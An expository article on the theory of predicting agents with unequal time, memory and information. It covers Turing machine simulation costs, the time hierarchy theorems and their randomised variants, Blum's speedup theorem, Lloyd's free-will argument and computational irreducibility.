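# Predicting weaker and stronger agents: what time, memory and information allow

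## What does it take to predict an agent?

Predicting an agent means stating what it will do before it acts. People constantly predict one another, and programs make predictions too. A chess engine anticipates its opponent's replies, and a gatekeeper program judges whether a piece of code would do damage if it ran. Usually one side computes faster, remembers more, or has information the other lacks. The theory of prediction between unequal agents is about when the better-equipped side can reliably predict the other, and when its advantage doesn't help. Much of the theory comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that measures how many steps and how much memory a problem requires. The rest comes from game theory, cryptography and decision theory.

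The predictor is the agent or program that issues the forecast, and the target is the one whose action it forecasts. The theory treats both as programs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make this workable by defining an agent as a machine plus a program that runs on it. At every tick, the machine takes the program's internal state and the agent's latest perception, and produces a new internal state and an action, or possibly no action yet if the program is still computing. Chess engines and mail-sorting machines fit this definition easily. Human beings may or may not fit it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, regards it as an unsolved scientific question whether physics lets an outsider gather enough information about a brain to forecast it.

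### Programs, steps and simulation

Counting a program's steps requires an exact definition of a step, and the usual choice is a step of a Turing machine. Alan Turing described these simple abstract devices in the 1930s to investigate what can be computed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. The version in *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) has several tapes, each a long row of cells with one symbol per cell. Each tape has a head that reads one cell at a time and, except on the input tape, can also write to it. A register holds the machine's current state, which is one of a fixed, finite number of states. In one step, the machine reads the symbols under its heads, looks up the rule for those symbols and its current state in a finite table, writes new symbols, changes state, and moves each head by at most one cell. It stops when it enters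 a special halting state.

Arora and Barak give the example of a machine that tests whether a string reads the same in both directions. It copies the string to a second tape, then moves one head forwards and the other backwards, comparing symbols as it goes. For a string of n symbols, this takes fewer than 3n steps. Machines of this simple kind can carry out any program in an ordinary programming language. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a language model as such a machine, with one tape for the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed), one for the prompt, and one as scratch space for working out the next symbols. The machine appends those symbols to the prompt and starts again.

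"Time" in this theory means the number of steps. A faster chip shortens the wait but doesn't change that number. Theorists are most interested in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Three growth rates come up often, namely n, n log n and n squared. The logarithm of n, written log n, is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, so it is about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million.

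| n | n log n | n squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | about 22,000 | 4 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 million | 1 trillion |

Theorists usually ignore constant factors, and write O(n²) for anything that stays below some fixed multiple of n² once n is large enough. This is sensible for large n but can mislead for small n. For example, 100 n log n and n² are almost equal at n = 1,000, but at n = 1,000,000 they are about 2 billion and 1 trillion. We may therefore learn little about one particular short program from a result about growth rates.

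The most direct way to predict what a program will do is to simulate it by running a copy step by step. This is possible because a program's table of rules is finite, so one can write it as a string of 0s and 1s and give it to another machine as input. Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can run every other machine this way. The simulator keeps the target's rule table on one tape, its current state on another, and the contents of its tapes on a third. For each step of the target, the simulator finds the matching row in the table and carries out its instructions.

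All this takes extra steps, called the simulation overhead. Searching the table multiplies the number of steps by a factor that depends on the table's size. The tapes add more overhead, because the simulator has a fixed number of them and the target may have more. A simple solution is to interleave the target's tapes on one long tape and sweep back and forth over the used stretch for every step of the target. After T steps that stretch can be a few times T cells long, so simulating T steps takes on the order of T squared steps. A more efficient layout, which Arora and Barak credit to Hennie and Stearns, reduces this to C times T log T, where C depends on the target's alphabet, tapes and states but not on the length of its input. A predictor that cannot be sure the target ever halts also needs a step limit. Adding a counter lets the simulator take such a limit and report failure if the target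 has not halted by then.

Aaronson concludes that computing power is no deep obstacle to one agent predicting another, because Alice needs only "a bit more computational power" than Bob to predict him. This is right about growth rates, but if Alice has a deadline, a tenfold overhead can determine whether she finishes in time.

### Six ways to be at a disadvantage

Suppose a target reads a ten-bit question (one of 1,024 possible strings of 0s and 1s), works for 1,000 steps using 300 cells of memory, and answers yes or no. It also carries one private bit from earlier work, which may affect the answer. Suppose too that a simulator takes ten steps to simulate each step of the target, roughly what T log T gives when T is 1,000.

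A fully equipped predictor has the target's code, the question, the private bit, enough memory to hold a copy of the target, and time to run 10,000 steps before the target answers, so it can predict the answer with certainty. A weaker predictor may be short of any of six resources: total steps, speed to meet a deadline, memory, knowledge of the code, observations of past behaviour, and knowledge of the present input and private state.

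A predictor with 5,000 total steps can run its copy of a 1,000-step target only as far as step 500. That is enough if the target settles its answer by step 400 and then idles. The predictor can also succeed if the target spends its 1,000 steps adding up a long series for which the predictor has a formula. Otherwise, the half-finished computation may leave both answers possible, and the time hierarchy theorems rule out any general method for closing the gap.

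A predictor with no limit on its number of steps can still be too slow. For example, a target might run 1,000 steps a second and answer after one second. If the predictor runs 5,000 steps a second but needs 10,000 steps to simulate the target, its forecast will be correct but arrive a second late. Russell and Subramanian call a function computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible if a program on the given machine returns it at the right moment. Their example is a chess program that would find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

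Advance notice can make up for low speed. The slow predictor can work through all 1,024 questions beforehand, with both values of the private bit, in a little over an hour, then look up the stored answer when the question arrives. This works because there are few possible questions; with forty-bit questions there would be more than a trillion. Some deadlines also come at unknown times, and a predictor that might have to answer at any moment does better to have a rough forecast ready before it starts on the exact one.

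Too little memory can stop a predictor from running the copy directly, however much time it has. The predictor must hold the target's rule table and everything the target has written so far, so one with only 100 free cells cannot run this target, which uses 300. It can still forecast a target whose answer depends on one bit of the question, if it can find that out from the code. The target's running time limits how much memory the predictor needs. Since each head moves at most one cell per step, a 1,000-step program cannot fill much more than 1,000 cells on any tape.

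Without the code, the predictor must rely on past observations of the target. If it has watched the target answer this very question with the same private bit, it can repeat the old answer, so a complete set of 2,048 observations would serve as well as the code. For anything it has not observed, it must extrapolate, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how badly that can go. The paper imagines a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does to patients in its training population. An observer has seen all of that data. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two internal models fit every past observation equally well but disagree about the new patients. One gives an average benefit of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0,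 while the other gives 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The AI will choose the treatment its own model favours, and the observer cannot find out which model it has by watching it longer in the old population.

A missing record matters less if the predictor has the code, but it can still make prediction harder, because past answers contain information about the private state. If the predictor knows yesterday's question and answer, and the private bit has not changed since, it can simulate yesterday's run with the bit set to 0 and then to 1, and keep the value that reproduces the answer. If both values reproduce it, the predictor has learned nothing about the bit and needs another day's record.

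Finally, the predictor needs the target's current inputs. A predictor that has everything except the question can still compute all 1,024 answers. Suppose 900 of them are yes. If every question is equally likely, guessing "yes" is right about 88 per cent of the time, but the predictor can't tell when the answer will be no. Hiding the private bit can reduce accuracy further. Suppose flipping the bit reverses the answer to every question, and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor with the code, the question and unlimited computing power is then right half the time. Aaronson points out that one can trivially build an unpredictable system by letting its behaviour depend on an input stream that the predictor never sees. His definition of prediction therefore gives the predictor a live copy of the target's inputs, or at least of those that anyone could reasonably intercept.

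Language models usually choose their next word partly by chance. Franco and Gershenson point out that one can always turn a random agent into a deterministic one that receives its random bits as extra input. A predictor can simulate the agent exactly if it has those bits, but otherwise it can at best work out the odds.

### What counts as a successful forecast

People who disagree about whether some agent is predictable often have different tasks in mind. Four distinctions account for most of the confusion.

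How hard it is to predict an agent depends partly on how many targets the method has to get right: a single known one, every member of a class, or only most members. For one program facing one yes-or-no question, a perfect predictor always exists and needs almost no computation, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. So a proof that prediction is impossible has to concern a method that must handle many targets or many questions. Aaronson builds this requirement into his definition by telling the predictor only which reference class the target comes from, since a predictor that started with a perfect copy of the target would have nothing left to do.

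A worst-case standard requires a method to succeed on every member of the class, while an average-case standard requires success only on most members drawn from a stated distribution. A method can do far better by the second standard than by the first. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million short random programs and checked whether each would ever perform a forbidden operation. About 1.6 per cent would. Among the longest programs, those of 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the offenders, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 128-step test missed no offenders of any length, but it would miss a program written to wait until step 129 before performing the forbidden operation. Programs that people write for a purpose may well delay their important actions more often than random programs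 do.

A predictor can do better than chance without being certain. Aaronson discusses a brain-scanning experiment in which Soon and colleagues forecast which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, and were right around 60 per cent of the time. Such forecasts would make money over many rounds of betting, but they guarantee nothing about the next press. Even high accuracy can mean little. Against the target that answers yes to 900 questions out of 1,024, a predictor with 88 per cent accuracy may have learned only to say yes. A predictor that gives probabilities can also answer "50/50" to everything and never be plainly wrong. Aaronson puts the burden on the predictor to show that its odds reflect real chance in the target, and not just ignorance of something it could have measured.

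A forecast may also name the exact action or only some broad feature of it. Bellot and colleagues call an agent strongly predictable in a new setting if the evidence is enough to identify the one action it will take, and weakly predictable if the evidence rules out at least one action. Weak predictability is often enough for safety, provided the action ruled out is the dangerous one. The two are equivalent for a single yes-or-no answer, because ruling out "no" leaves only "yes". The observer can therefore predict the medical AI neither strongly nor weakly. The two differ over longer stretches of behaviour. A predictor that cannot see the questions can't be certain of the 1,000-step program's next answer, but it can tell that the answer will come at step 1,000 and that about 88 of a hundred random questions will get a yes.

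The remaining distinction is whether the target can learn the forecast before it acts. An avoider is a target that does something else whenever it learns what it is predicted to do, so announcing a forecast to it makes the forecast false. Aaronson considers this a weak defence of unpredictability. Alice can seal her forecast in an envelope for Bob to open after he acts, or publish it in encrypted form and release the key afterwards, and Bob will find her success just as unsettling. However, if Bob has Alice's program, her data and enough steps to run the program, he can compute the forecast himself before he acts.

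## What do the time hierarchy theorems say about prediction?

The proofs of the time hierarchy theorems use an avoider that runs its predictor's program to show that certain predictors cannot exist. Roughly, any method that can forecast every program with a given running time must sometimes take longer than that itself.

### The diagonal argument

A program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inputs are strings too, and the same numbers can stand for them, which means that a program can receive any program's number as its input, including its own. Fix a time limit of T steps, which may grow with the combined length of the program and the input. Now imagine an endless table with a row for each program and a column for each input. An entry is "yes" if the program answers yes within T steps, and "no" if it answers no or is still running. Seth Lloyd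 (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses this convention about silence so that every entry has a value. The corner of the table might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | **no** | no |
| Program 4 | no | no | yes | **yes** |
| Flipped diagonal | no | no | yes | no |

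The last row holds the opposite of each entry in bold, so it differs from program 1's row on input 1 and from program 2's row on input 2. It matches program 4's row on the first three inputs but differs on the fourth. However far the table extends, the last row differs from every program's row on at least one input, so no program in the table gives the flipped answers within T steps.

Suppose someone has a predictor that takes the number of any program and any input, and returns the correct entry within T steps. One can build an avoider from it:

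1. Read an input k.
2. Run the predictor on program k with input k.
3. Answer the opposite of what the predictor returns.

The avoider's answers are the flipped diagonal. But the avoider is also a program, so it has a number, say c, and a row of its own. Given input c, the avoider runs the predictor on program c and input c. If the predictor returns "yes", the avoider answers "no", and if the predictor returns "no", the avoider answers "yes". The predictor is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be correct about every entry.

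This works only if the avoider also finishes within T steps. It takes all the predictor's steps, plus a few for each symbol of k to make a second copy of the input, and one or two to flip the answer. A Turing machine can offset these extra steps by treating several neighbouring tape symbols as one, which divides the running time of a long computation by any chosen constant. The proof therefore covers every predictor that finishes within T steps, as long as T is much larger than the length of the input.

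The proof applies however the predictor works, whether it is a formula, a trained neural network, or a store of past observations with a rule for new cases. It also shows that the predictor fails infinitely many times, because adding unused instructions to the avoider gives infinitely many variants with different numbers but the same answers. The predictor is wrong about each variant when the input is that variant's own number.

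A predictor that takes longer than T steps can avoid the contradiction. Suppose it needs 40T steps to simulate each program for T steps. An avoider built from this predictor needs more than 40T steps. It is still running when the T-step limit expires, so its entry in the table is "no". The predictor stops its simulation at the same point and correctly returns "no".

### The theorem and its conditions

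Textbooks state the time hierarchy theorems in terms of problems. The deterministic theorem, for machines that make no random choices, compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), where n is the length of the input. If both limits are time-constructible and f(n) log f(n) becomes a vanishing fraction of g(n) as n grows, then some program can solve a yes-or-no problem in O(g(n)) steps that no program can solve in O(f(n)) steps. For example, raising the limit from n<sup>2</sup> to n<sup>3</sup>, or even to n<sup>2.1</sup>, allows machines to solve additional problems.

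A limit f(n) is time-constructible if some machine, started on a string of n ones, halts after exactly f(n) steps. The proof uses that machine as a timer. A program that computes the flipped diagonal has to stop each simulation after f(n) steps, and it would exceed its own limit of g(n) if it spent too long working out when to stop. Familiar limits such as n<sup>2</sup>, n<sup>3</sup> and 2<sup>n</sup> are time-constructible.

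The conclusion can fail if the time limit is not time-constructible. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved the gap theorem: for any computable way of enlarging a time limit, even from t to 2<sup>t</sup>, there is some limit t for which the extra time makes no new problems solvable. Such limits are too large and irregular for anyone to choose as a deadline.

The logarithm in the theorem comes from the overhead of simulation. If a machine can simulate others of its kind at a fixed multiple of their running time, the logarithm disappears. Random-access machines, which can jump to any memory address in one step, can do this, so a constant factor more time is enough for them to solve new problems. Martin Fürer proved in 1982 that a tape machine with at least two tapes can do the same for targets with the same number of tapes.

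### What simulation costs

The diagonal argument gives a lower bound on the time a fully general predictor needs, and the best known simulation gives an upper bound. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who proved the first time hierarchy theorem in 1965, used the simple sweeping method, which takes on the order of T<sup>2</sup> steps to simulate T steps.

A year later, Fred Hennie and Stearns reduced this to about T log T. Their simulator keeps its head near a fixed home position and shifts the contents of the simulated tapes past it. It divides the tape on both sides of home into zones that double in size, and keeps the zones partly empty to leave room for shifting. Most shifts disturb only the smallest zones. A zone of 1,024 cells needs rearranging at most about once in every 1,024 steps, and each rearrangement takes a few thousand steps, so rearranging that zone takes a small multiple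 of T steps over the whole run. The same is true of each of the roughly log T zones, so the total is about T log T.

For a target of 10<sup>12</sup> steps, log T is about 40. The table shows what this would mean for machines that run a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors.

| | Steps | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 10<sup>12</sup> | 17 minutes |
| Hennie and Stearns's simulation | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 11 hours |
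| Hartmanis and Stearns's simulation | 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 million years |

The constants can be large. If each simulated step takes ten times as long because the target has a large table of rules, 11 hours becomes nearly five days.

These figures are for tape machines simulating tape machines. Ordinary computers are closer to random-access machines, which can simulate T steps of a tape machine in O(T) steps. The best known method for simulating T steps of a random-access machine on a tape machine takes on the order of T<sup>2</sup> steps.

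*Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives evidence that nobody will do much better. It defines a problem whose input is a list of n blocks of symbols, and gives the machine access to a large table of random values. The machine looks up blocks in the table three at a time, starting from the first, and each lookup returns the positions of the blocks to look up next. After n rounds, the answer is the first bit of the final position. A random-access machine jumps straight to each position and finishes in time proportional to the length of the input. A tape machine has to move its heads to each position, and it can't start moving them until the previous lookup has returned that position.

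The proof first shows that a tape machine that skips a lookup has no information about any later position, so it can only guess the answer, and that it is very unlikely to make the right lookups out of order by chance. Second, the proof shows that consecutive lookups are usually at least n steps apart. If they were closer, much of the list could be reconstructed from the symbols within n cells of the heads, but a random list can't be compressed that much. The n rounds take about n steps each, so the total is close to n<sup>2</sup>. A tape machine with substantially less time gives the right answer with probability barely above one half.

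Theorists call the random table a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each query in one step with a fixed random value. Chen and Wang's theorem holds for nearly all such tables, but it does not cover machines without a table. They suggest replacing the table with SHA-256, a public program whose output looks random. Anyone can run the resulting problem, but nobody has proved that it is hard for tape machines.

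Such a proof would be a breakthrough. A tape machine that can make lucky guesses (a nondeterministic machine) can simulate a random-access machine with only a logarithmic-factor slowdown. If ordinary tape machines need nearly T<sup>2</sup> steps for the same simulation, then guessing lets a tape machine solve some problems in n steps that take an ordinary one more than n<sup>1.99</sup>. The largest gap anyone has proved between the two kinds of tape machine is a factor that stays below 1.5 for inputs of any realistic length.

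Results for machines with a random oracle can also be misleading about ordinary machines. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) proves that ordinary machines can simulate guessing machines faster than many theorists thought possible, and the same statement is false for machines with a random oracle. That oracle accepts much longer queries than Chen and Wang's, so the comparison is loose. Chen and Wang's result is still good evidence that a tape-like predictor needs time quadratic in the running time of a random-access target. If both are tape machines, the overhead is at most a factor of about log T, and if both are random-access machines, it is a constant factor.

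### How unusual are the targets that defeat a predictor?

The diagonal argument guarantees some failures, but possibly very few. Suppose each program has a clear end and the machine ignores any symbols after it. If the avoider is 1,000 bits long, one in 2<sup>1000</sup> of all longer strings begins with the avoider's code and behaves as the avoider does. The argument proves no higher failure rate than that. A fast predictor could therefore be right about practically every program drawn at random without contradicting the theorem. Lloyd mentions a similar result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. Any given method must fail some fraction of the time, but successively better methods can keep shrinking that fraction.

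Programs can be hard to predict even when nobody deliberately made them perverse. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the time hierarchy theorem to prove a limit for a problem that programmers actually have. A pushdown automaton is a simple model of a program with recursive procedures. It has a finite set of control states and a stack that can record where to return after each procedure call. The reachability problem is to decide whether any run of the automaton can get from one given state to another. Software that checks other programs solves versions of this problem, for example to find out whether a program could ever reach a forbidden state.

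The known methods take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of states. Majumdar proves that no deterministic tape machine can solve the problem in N<sup>c</sup> steps for any exponent c below 2, where N is the size of the automaton. The proof converts any T-step computation into an automaton whose size is only about the square root of T, so that reachability in the automaton gives the result of the computation. Ignoring lower-order factors, a computation of 10<sup>12</sup> steps becomes an automaton of size 10<sup>6</sup>. A machine that solved reachability in N<sup>1.8</sup> steps could then predict the result of the trillion-step computation in about 63 billion steps. The same method would shorten every long computation, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

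The theorem also needs no unproved assumption. This is more valuable now because, according to Majumdar, researchers have refuted several conjectures that earlier limits for such problems depended on, including the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow certain searches must be.

Majumdar's limit covers only the worst case, so a fast method might still succeed on most automata that programmers meet. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) extends the idea to the average case. It constructs a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve using memory proportional to the input length n. On random inputs, every tape machine that runs for substantially fewer than n√(log n) steps predicts the answer barely better than a coin flip, even if it makes random choices or is a quantum computer.

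However, n√(log n) is not much time. For an input of a million symbols, it is about 4.5 million steps, enough to read the input a few times. The program that solves the problem exactly, by contrast, may need exponentially many steps. The theorem shows that a target can be unpredictable on average, but only to a predictor that has time to do little more than read the input.

### Randomised targets

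A target that makes random choices may answer the same question differently on different runs, so the natural task is to predict its more likely answer. Theorists mostly study bounded-error machines, which on every input give one of two possible answers with probability at least 2/3. With enough time, a predictor can run a copy of such a machine 101 times with fresh random choices and take the majority answer. This will match the machine's more likely answer over 99.9% of the time.

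Proving that a faster predictor must fail is much harder. The diagonal argument begins by listing all the programs and flipping their answers. Flipping works if a program answers yes 70 per cent of the time, because the flipped program answers no 70 per cent of the time. But some randomised programs answer yes 50 per cent of the time on some inputs. The flipped program then also answers yes 50 per cent of the time, so it isn't a bounded-error machine and doesn't solve any problem of the required kind. Such programs can't in general be left off the list because, as Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025) point out in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, no algorithm can decide whether a given machine has bounded error on every input.

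A weaker version of the theorem concerns promise problems, which require a correct answer only on inputs that satisfy a stated condition. For prediction, the condition would be that the target gives one particular answer with probability at least 2/3. Many researchers thought the diagonal argument easily proved this version. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich, commenting on a note by Songhua He, admits that he held this "false belief".

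The mistake shows up when an avoider runs a randomised predictor on itself and gives the opposite answer. If the predictor returns "yes" half the time, the avoider answers "no" half the time, so neither answer is likelier. The predictor only has to be right when one answer is clearly likelier, so there is no contradiction.

Songhua He (2025), in *A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME*, repaired the proof with a technique called delayed diagonalisation, which Stanislav Žák and others had developed for guessing machines. The idea is to put a long chain of inputs between the target's answer and its opposite:

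1. For each randomised machine M, choose a range of input lengths from a short one, l, to an enormously longer one, r. There is one input of each length, a string of ones. The length r is so large that a program with an input of that length has time to try every sequence of random choices M could make on the input of length l.
2. Define a new problem. At each length below r, the correct answer is the answer M clearly favours on the input one symbol longer. If M favours neither, the problem requires no answer there.
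3. At length r, the correct answer is "yes" if M clearly favours "no" at length l, and "no" otherwise.

M cannot solve this problem. Suppose first that M has a clear-cut answer at every length from l to r. If M solved the problem, its answer at each length would equal its answer at the next, so its answers at l and r would be the same. But the correct answer at r is the opposite of M's answer at l, so M is wrong somewhere. Now suppose that M has no clear-cut answer at some of these lengths, and take the longest of them. If it is shorter than r, M has a clear-cut answer at the next length, and the problem requires that same answer here. If it is r, the problem always requires an answer. M fails to give the required answer in both cases.

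The resulting theorem resembles the deterministic one. If t and g are suitable time limits and g(n) grows faster than t(n + 1) log t(n + 1), randomised machines can solve more promise problems in g(n) steps than in t(n). A randomised predictor limited to t(n) steps must therefore fail on some target that runs for g(n) steps, in a case where the target's answer is clear-cut.

The full version, for machines with bounded error on every input, still seems to be open. He described it as open in December 2025, and no proof appears to have come out by early December 2026. The other main partial result, by Gajulapalli and colleagues, adds one bit of "advice", a hint that may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. In September 2026, *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* still listed only approaches that use advice or an unproved assumption, and noted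 that the promise version does not settle the full one.

Most of the known conditional routes would remove the 50/50 problem. Gajulapalli and colleagues mention one that needs a way to estimate how often a randomised computation outputs yes and get the same estimate on nearly every run. If the true figure is 50 per cent, ordinary sampling may give 49 per cent on one run and 51 on the next. With a stable estimate, an avoider could output no whenever the estimate is at least 50 per cent and yes otherwise, and it would itself have bounded error.

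Another route would be to show that deterministic programs can replace randomised ones. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) cites Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson's theorem that if certain problems that take exponential time also need exponentially large circuits, then deterministic programs can do whatever bounded-error programs do, with only a polynomial slowdown. A rough version of the full hierarchy would then follow from the deterministic hierarchy theorem. The gap is probably in the available proofs, so it gives little reason to hope for fast general predictors of randomised targets.

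### Lloyd's argument about free will

Lloyd uses the theorem to explain why people feel that their choices are free. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision, which includes people, dogs and thermostats. He assumes that the laws of physics govern all deciders and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws, so he treats a deliberating person as a program.

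Lloyd begins with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. No general method can therefore tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision. A deadline removes this obstacle, because one can run a copy of the decider until the deadline and treat a missing answer as a no. Lloyd then uses the diagonal argument to show that any general method for forecasting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. He extends this to a decider that can simulate other deciders and itself, and concludes that it cannot answer every question about its own decisions as fast as it makes them. He therefore argues that we feel free because we generally cannot know what we will decide until we have thought it through, and that this would be so even in a fully deterministic world.

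The mathematics supports Lloyd fairly well up to this point. But he also makes a much stronger claim, that anyone who wants to know a decision "has to put in at least as much effort" as the decider did. This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that every fast general method gets some decider wrong, and Lloyd's claim requires every fast method to fail for every decider.

A decider that counts to a billion and then answers yes to every question takes more than a billion steps, but a program that immediately prints "yes" predicts it perfectly. That program is a very bad general predictor, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict this decider. Elsewhere Lloyd says that predictors must put in at least as much effort "on average". That doesn't follow either, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an extremely low failure rate.

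Lloyd's appendix contains a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. She presumably didn't simulate his deliberations, since remembering the previous lunches was enough. Lloyd tells the story to show that others can know what a person will choose before that person does, but it also shows that they can sometimes know it with far less effort than the person spends deciding.

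Lloyd could retreat to the claim that some decisions have no shortcut. That is plausible for a chess player working through an unfamiliar position, where an outsider might have to do much the same analysis. But one would have to establish this by studying the particular target, because the time hierarchy theorem doesn't show that chess players, or people in general, are hard to predict.

The claim about self-knowledge needs the same correction. Lloyd proposes a "Turing test for free will", in which people ask themselves four questions: whether they are deciders, whether a computer could simulate their kind of reasoning, whether they can at least partly model themselves and others, and whether they can predict their own decisions beforehand. According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. Yet a regular at Josie's could keep a diary and forecast his own order from it. The theorem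 rules out a fast method that works for all of one's decisions, but it doesn't rule out forecasting most of them.

Aaronson replies to arguments of this kind that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. His reply applies even if there is no shortcut to Bob's decision. Bob cannot in general predict his decision before he finishes deliberating, but Alice can, by running a copy of his deliberation on a faster machine. The simulation results support Aaronson, provided that Alice has Bob's program and inputs and the same kind of memory. "Slightly more" then means a constant factor, or at worst a logarithmic one.

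Lloyd accepts much of this. He imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and announces the decision first, which he says would be demoralising. He also says that a decision remains undetermined from the decider's own point of view even if a neuroscientist has already predicted it correctly. His argument can therefore explain why Bob doesn't know what Bob will do, but it gives no reason to think that Alice doesn't know. Aaronson concludes more generally that unpredictability seems to depend on the observer, so he asks what the best possible predictor could forecast, given the laws of physics and the need to leave the target intact.

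## When can an agent be predicted faster than it runs?

The time hierarchy theorem limits only methods that must work for every program. A predictor with a single target needs only a method that works for that target, and sometimes a very fast one exists.

Suppose a program reads a number n and adds up 1, 2, 3 and so on to n, one number at a time. For n = 1 billion, it makes about a billion additions. A predictor can instead use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which comes from pairing 1 with n, 2 with n − 1 and so on, so that every pair adds up to n + 1. It then gets the total, 500,000,000,500,000,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. If the program reports only whether the total is even, the predictor needs only the last two binary digits of n, because the total is even exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 4.

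Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a more wasteful program. Given an input of 40 symbols, it computes the 2<sup>40</sup>th prime, roughly the trillionth, then halts without writing any output. A predictor that recognises the program's code can immediately predict that the output will be empty. It can do the same for infinitely many variants that differ only in having extra, unused internal states.

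Someone has to find the shortcut first, though. The formula for the sum works for every n, so a long search for it can be worthwhile if the predictor expects many questions. A predictor that meets an unfamiliar program shortly before a deadline may do better to start simulating. No method can find every shortcut, either. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can recognise every program that always gives the same output.

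### Blum's speedup theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some behaviours have no fastest correct predictor. As *Blum Complexity Measures* (2004) states the theorem, there is a yes-or-no problem such that if some program solves it in t(n) steps, another solves it in log t(n) steps. That would cut a trillion steps to about 40. The theorem applies to the second program too, so there is always a faster one.

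Each program in the sequence is faster than the one before only on inputs above a certain length, and that length keeps rising. The sequence can therefore continue forever even though no program can take fewer than zero steps.

Blum's problem resembles the flipped diagonal. The correct answer for input n is found by running programs 1 to n on it, each with its own time limit. The limit is enormous for program 1 and falls steeply from each program to the next. The lowest-numbered program that answers in time and was not crossed off on an earlier input is now crossed off, and the correct answer is the opposite of its answer. If there is no such program, the correct answer is "no". A program that solves the problem must therefore exceed its own limit on all but a finite number of inputs, because otherwise it would eventually be crossed off, and its answer on that input would be wrong.

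The direct way to solve the problem is to carry out this procedure, which spends nearly all its time running the low-numbered programs. But the first 100 programs can cause at most 100 crossings-off. Once the inputs are long enough, a solver with a built-in list of these crossings-off needs to run only the later programs, whose limits are far lower. A solver with a list for the first 200 programs is faster still.

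There is no general method for working out the list, because an entry such as "program 7 never gets crossed off" is a fact about infinitely many inputs. So a predictor may have no way to find the faster solver, even though it exists. If a target's job is to solve Blum's problem, "the time needed to predict this target" has no definite value, because for any predictor there is another that is enormously faster on long inputs.

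This probably matters little for ordinary targets. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) points out that Blum's function is artificial, and Zwirn reports in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) that most researchers think no natural problem behaves this way. One can rule out this behavior for a given problem by proving that every program needs at least h(n) steps and finding one that takes a fixed multiple of h(n), but such proofs are often hard to find.

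Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs that come with a proof of correctness. He describes an algorithm that is at most about five times slower than the fastest of these, apart from lower-order terms. It divides its time between searching all possible proofs and running the best program it has found so far. Given the billion additions, it would eventually prove that the formula gives the same total and switch to the formula. But the search for a proof could take longer than the age of the universe, so the algorithm doesn't help a predictor with a deadline.

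### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) popularised the idea that for many processes, the only way to learn the outcome is to work through practically every step. Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible. By contrast, astronomers can forecast a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without following the planet's molecules.

His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. They also show how hard it is to recognise irreducibility by looking. In one of them, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row, and otherwise becomes white. A single black cell then grows into an intricate pattern of nested triangles. Reaching row 1,000,000 directly takes about a trillion cell updates, but a shortcut gives the colour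 of any cell in that row without computing the earlier rows. Only every second cell in row n can be black. If these cells are numbered from 0 to n, cell j is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of j is in a place where n also has a 1. For row 1,000,000, checking a cell means comparing two strings of 20 binary digits.

Other rules produce patterns for which nobody knows a comparable trick, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram didn't define irreducibility precisely enough for anyone to prove that a rule has no such trick. Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed an exact definition, which Krumm and Müller summarise. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every efficient program that computes f(n) must also compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). The sum of the numbers from 1 to n fails this test, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the billionth sum without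 computing any of the earlier ones. Krumm and Müller say it isn't clear how many functions pass.

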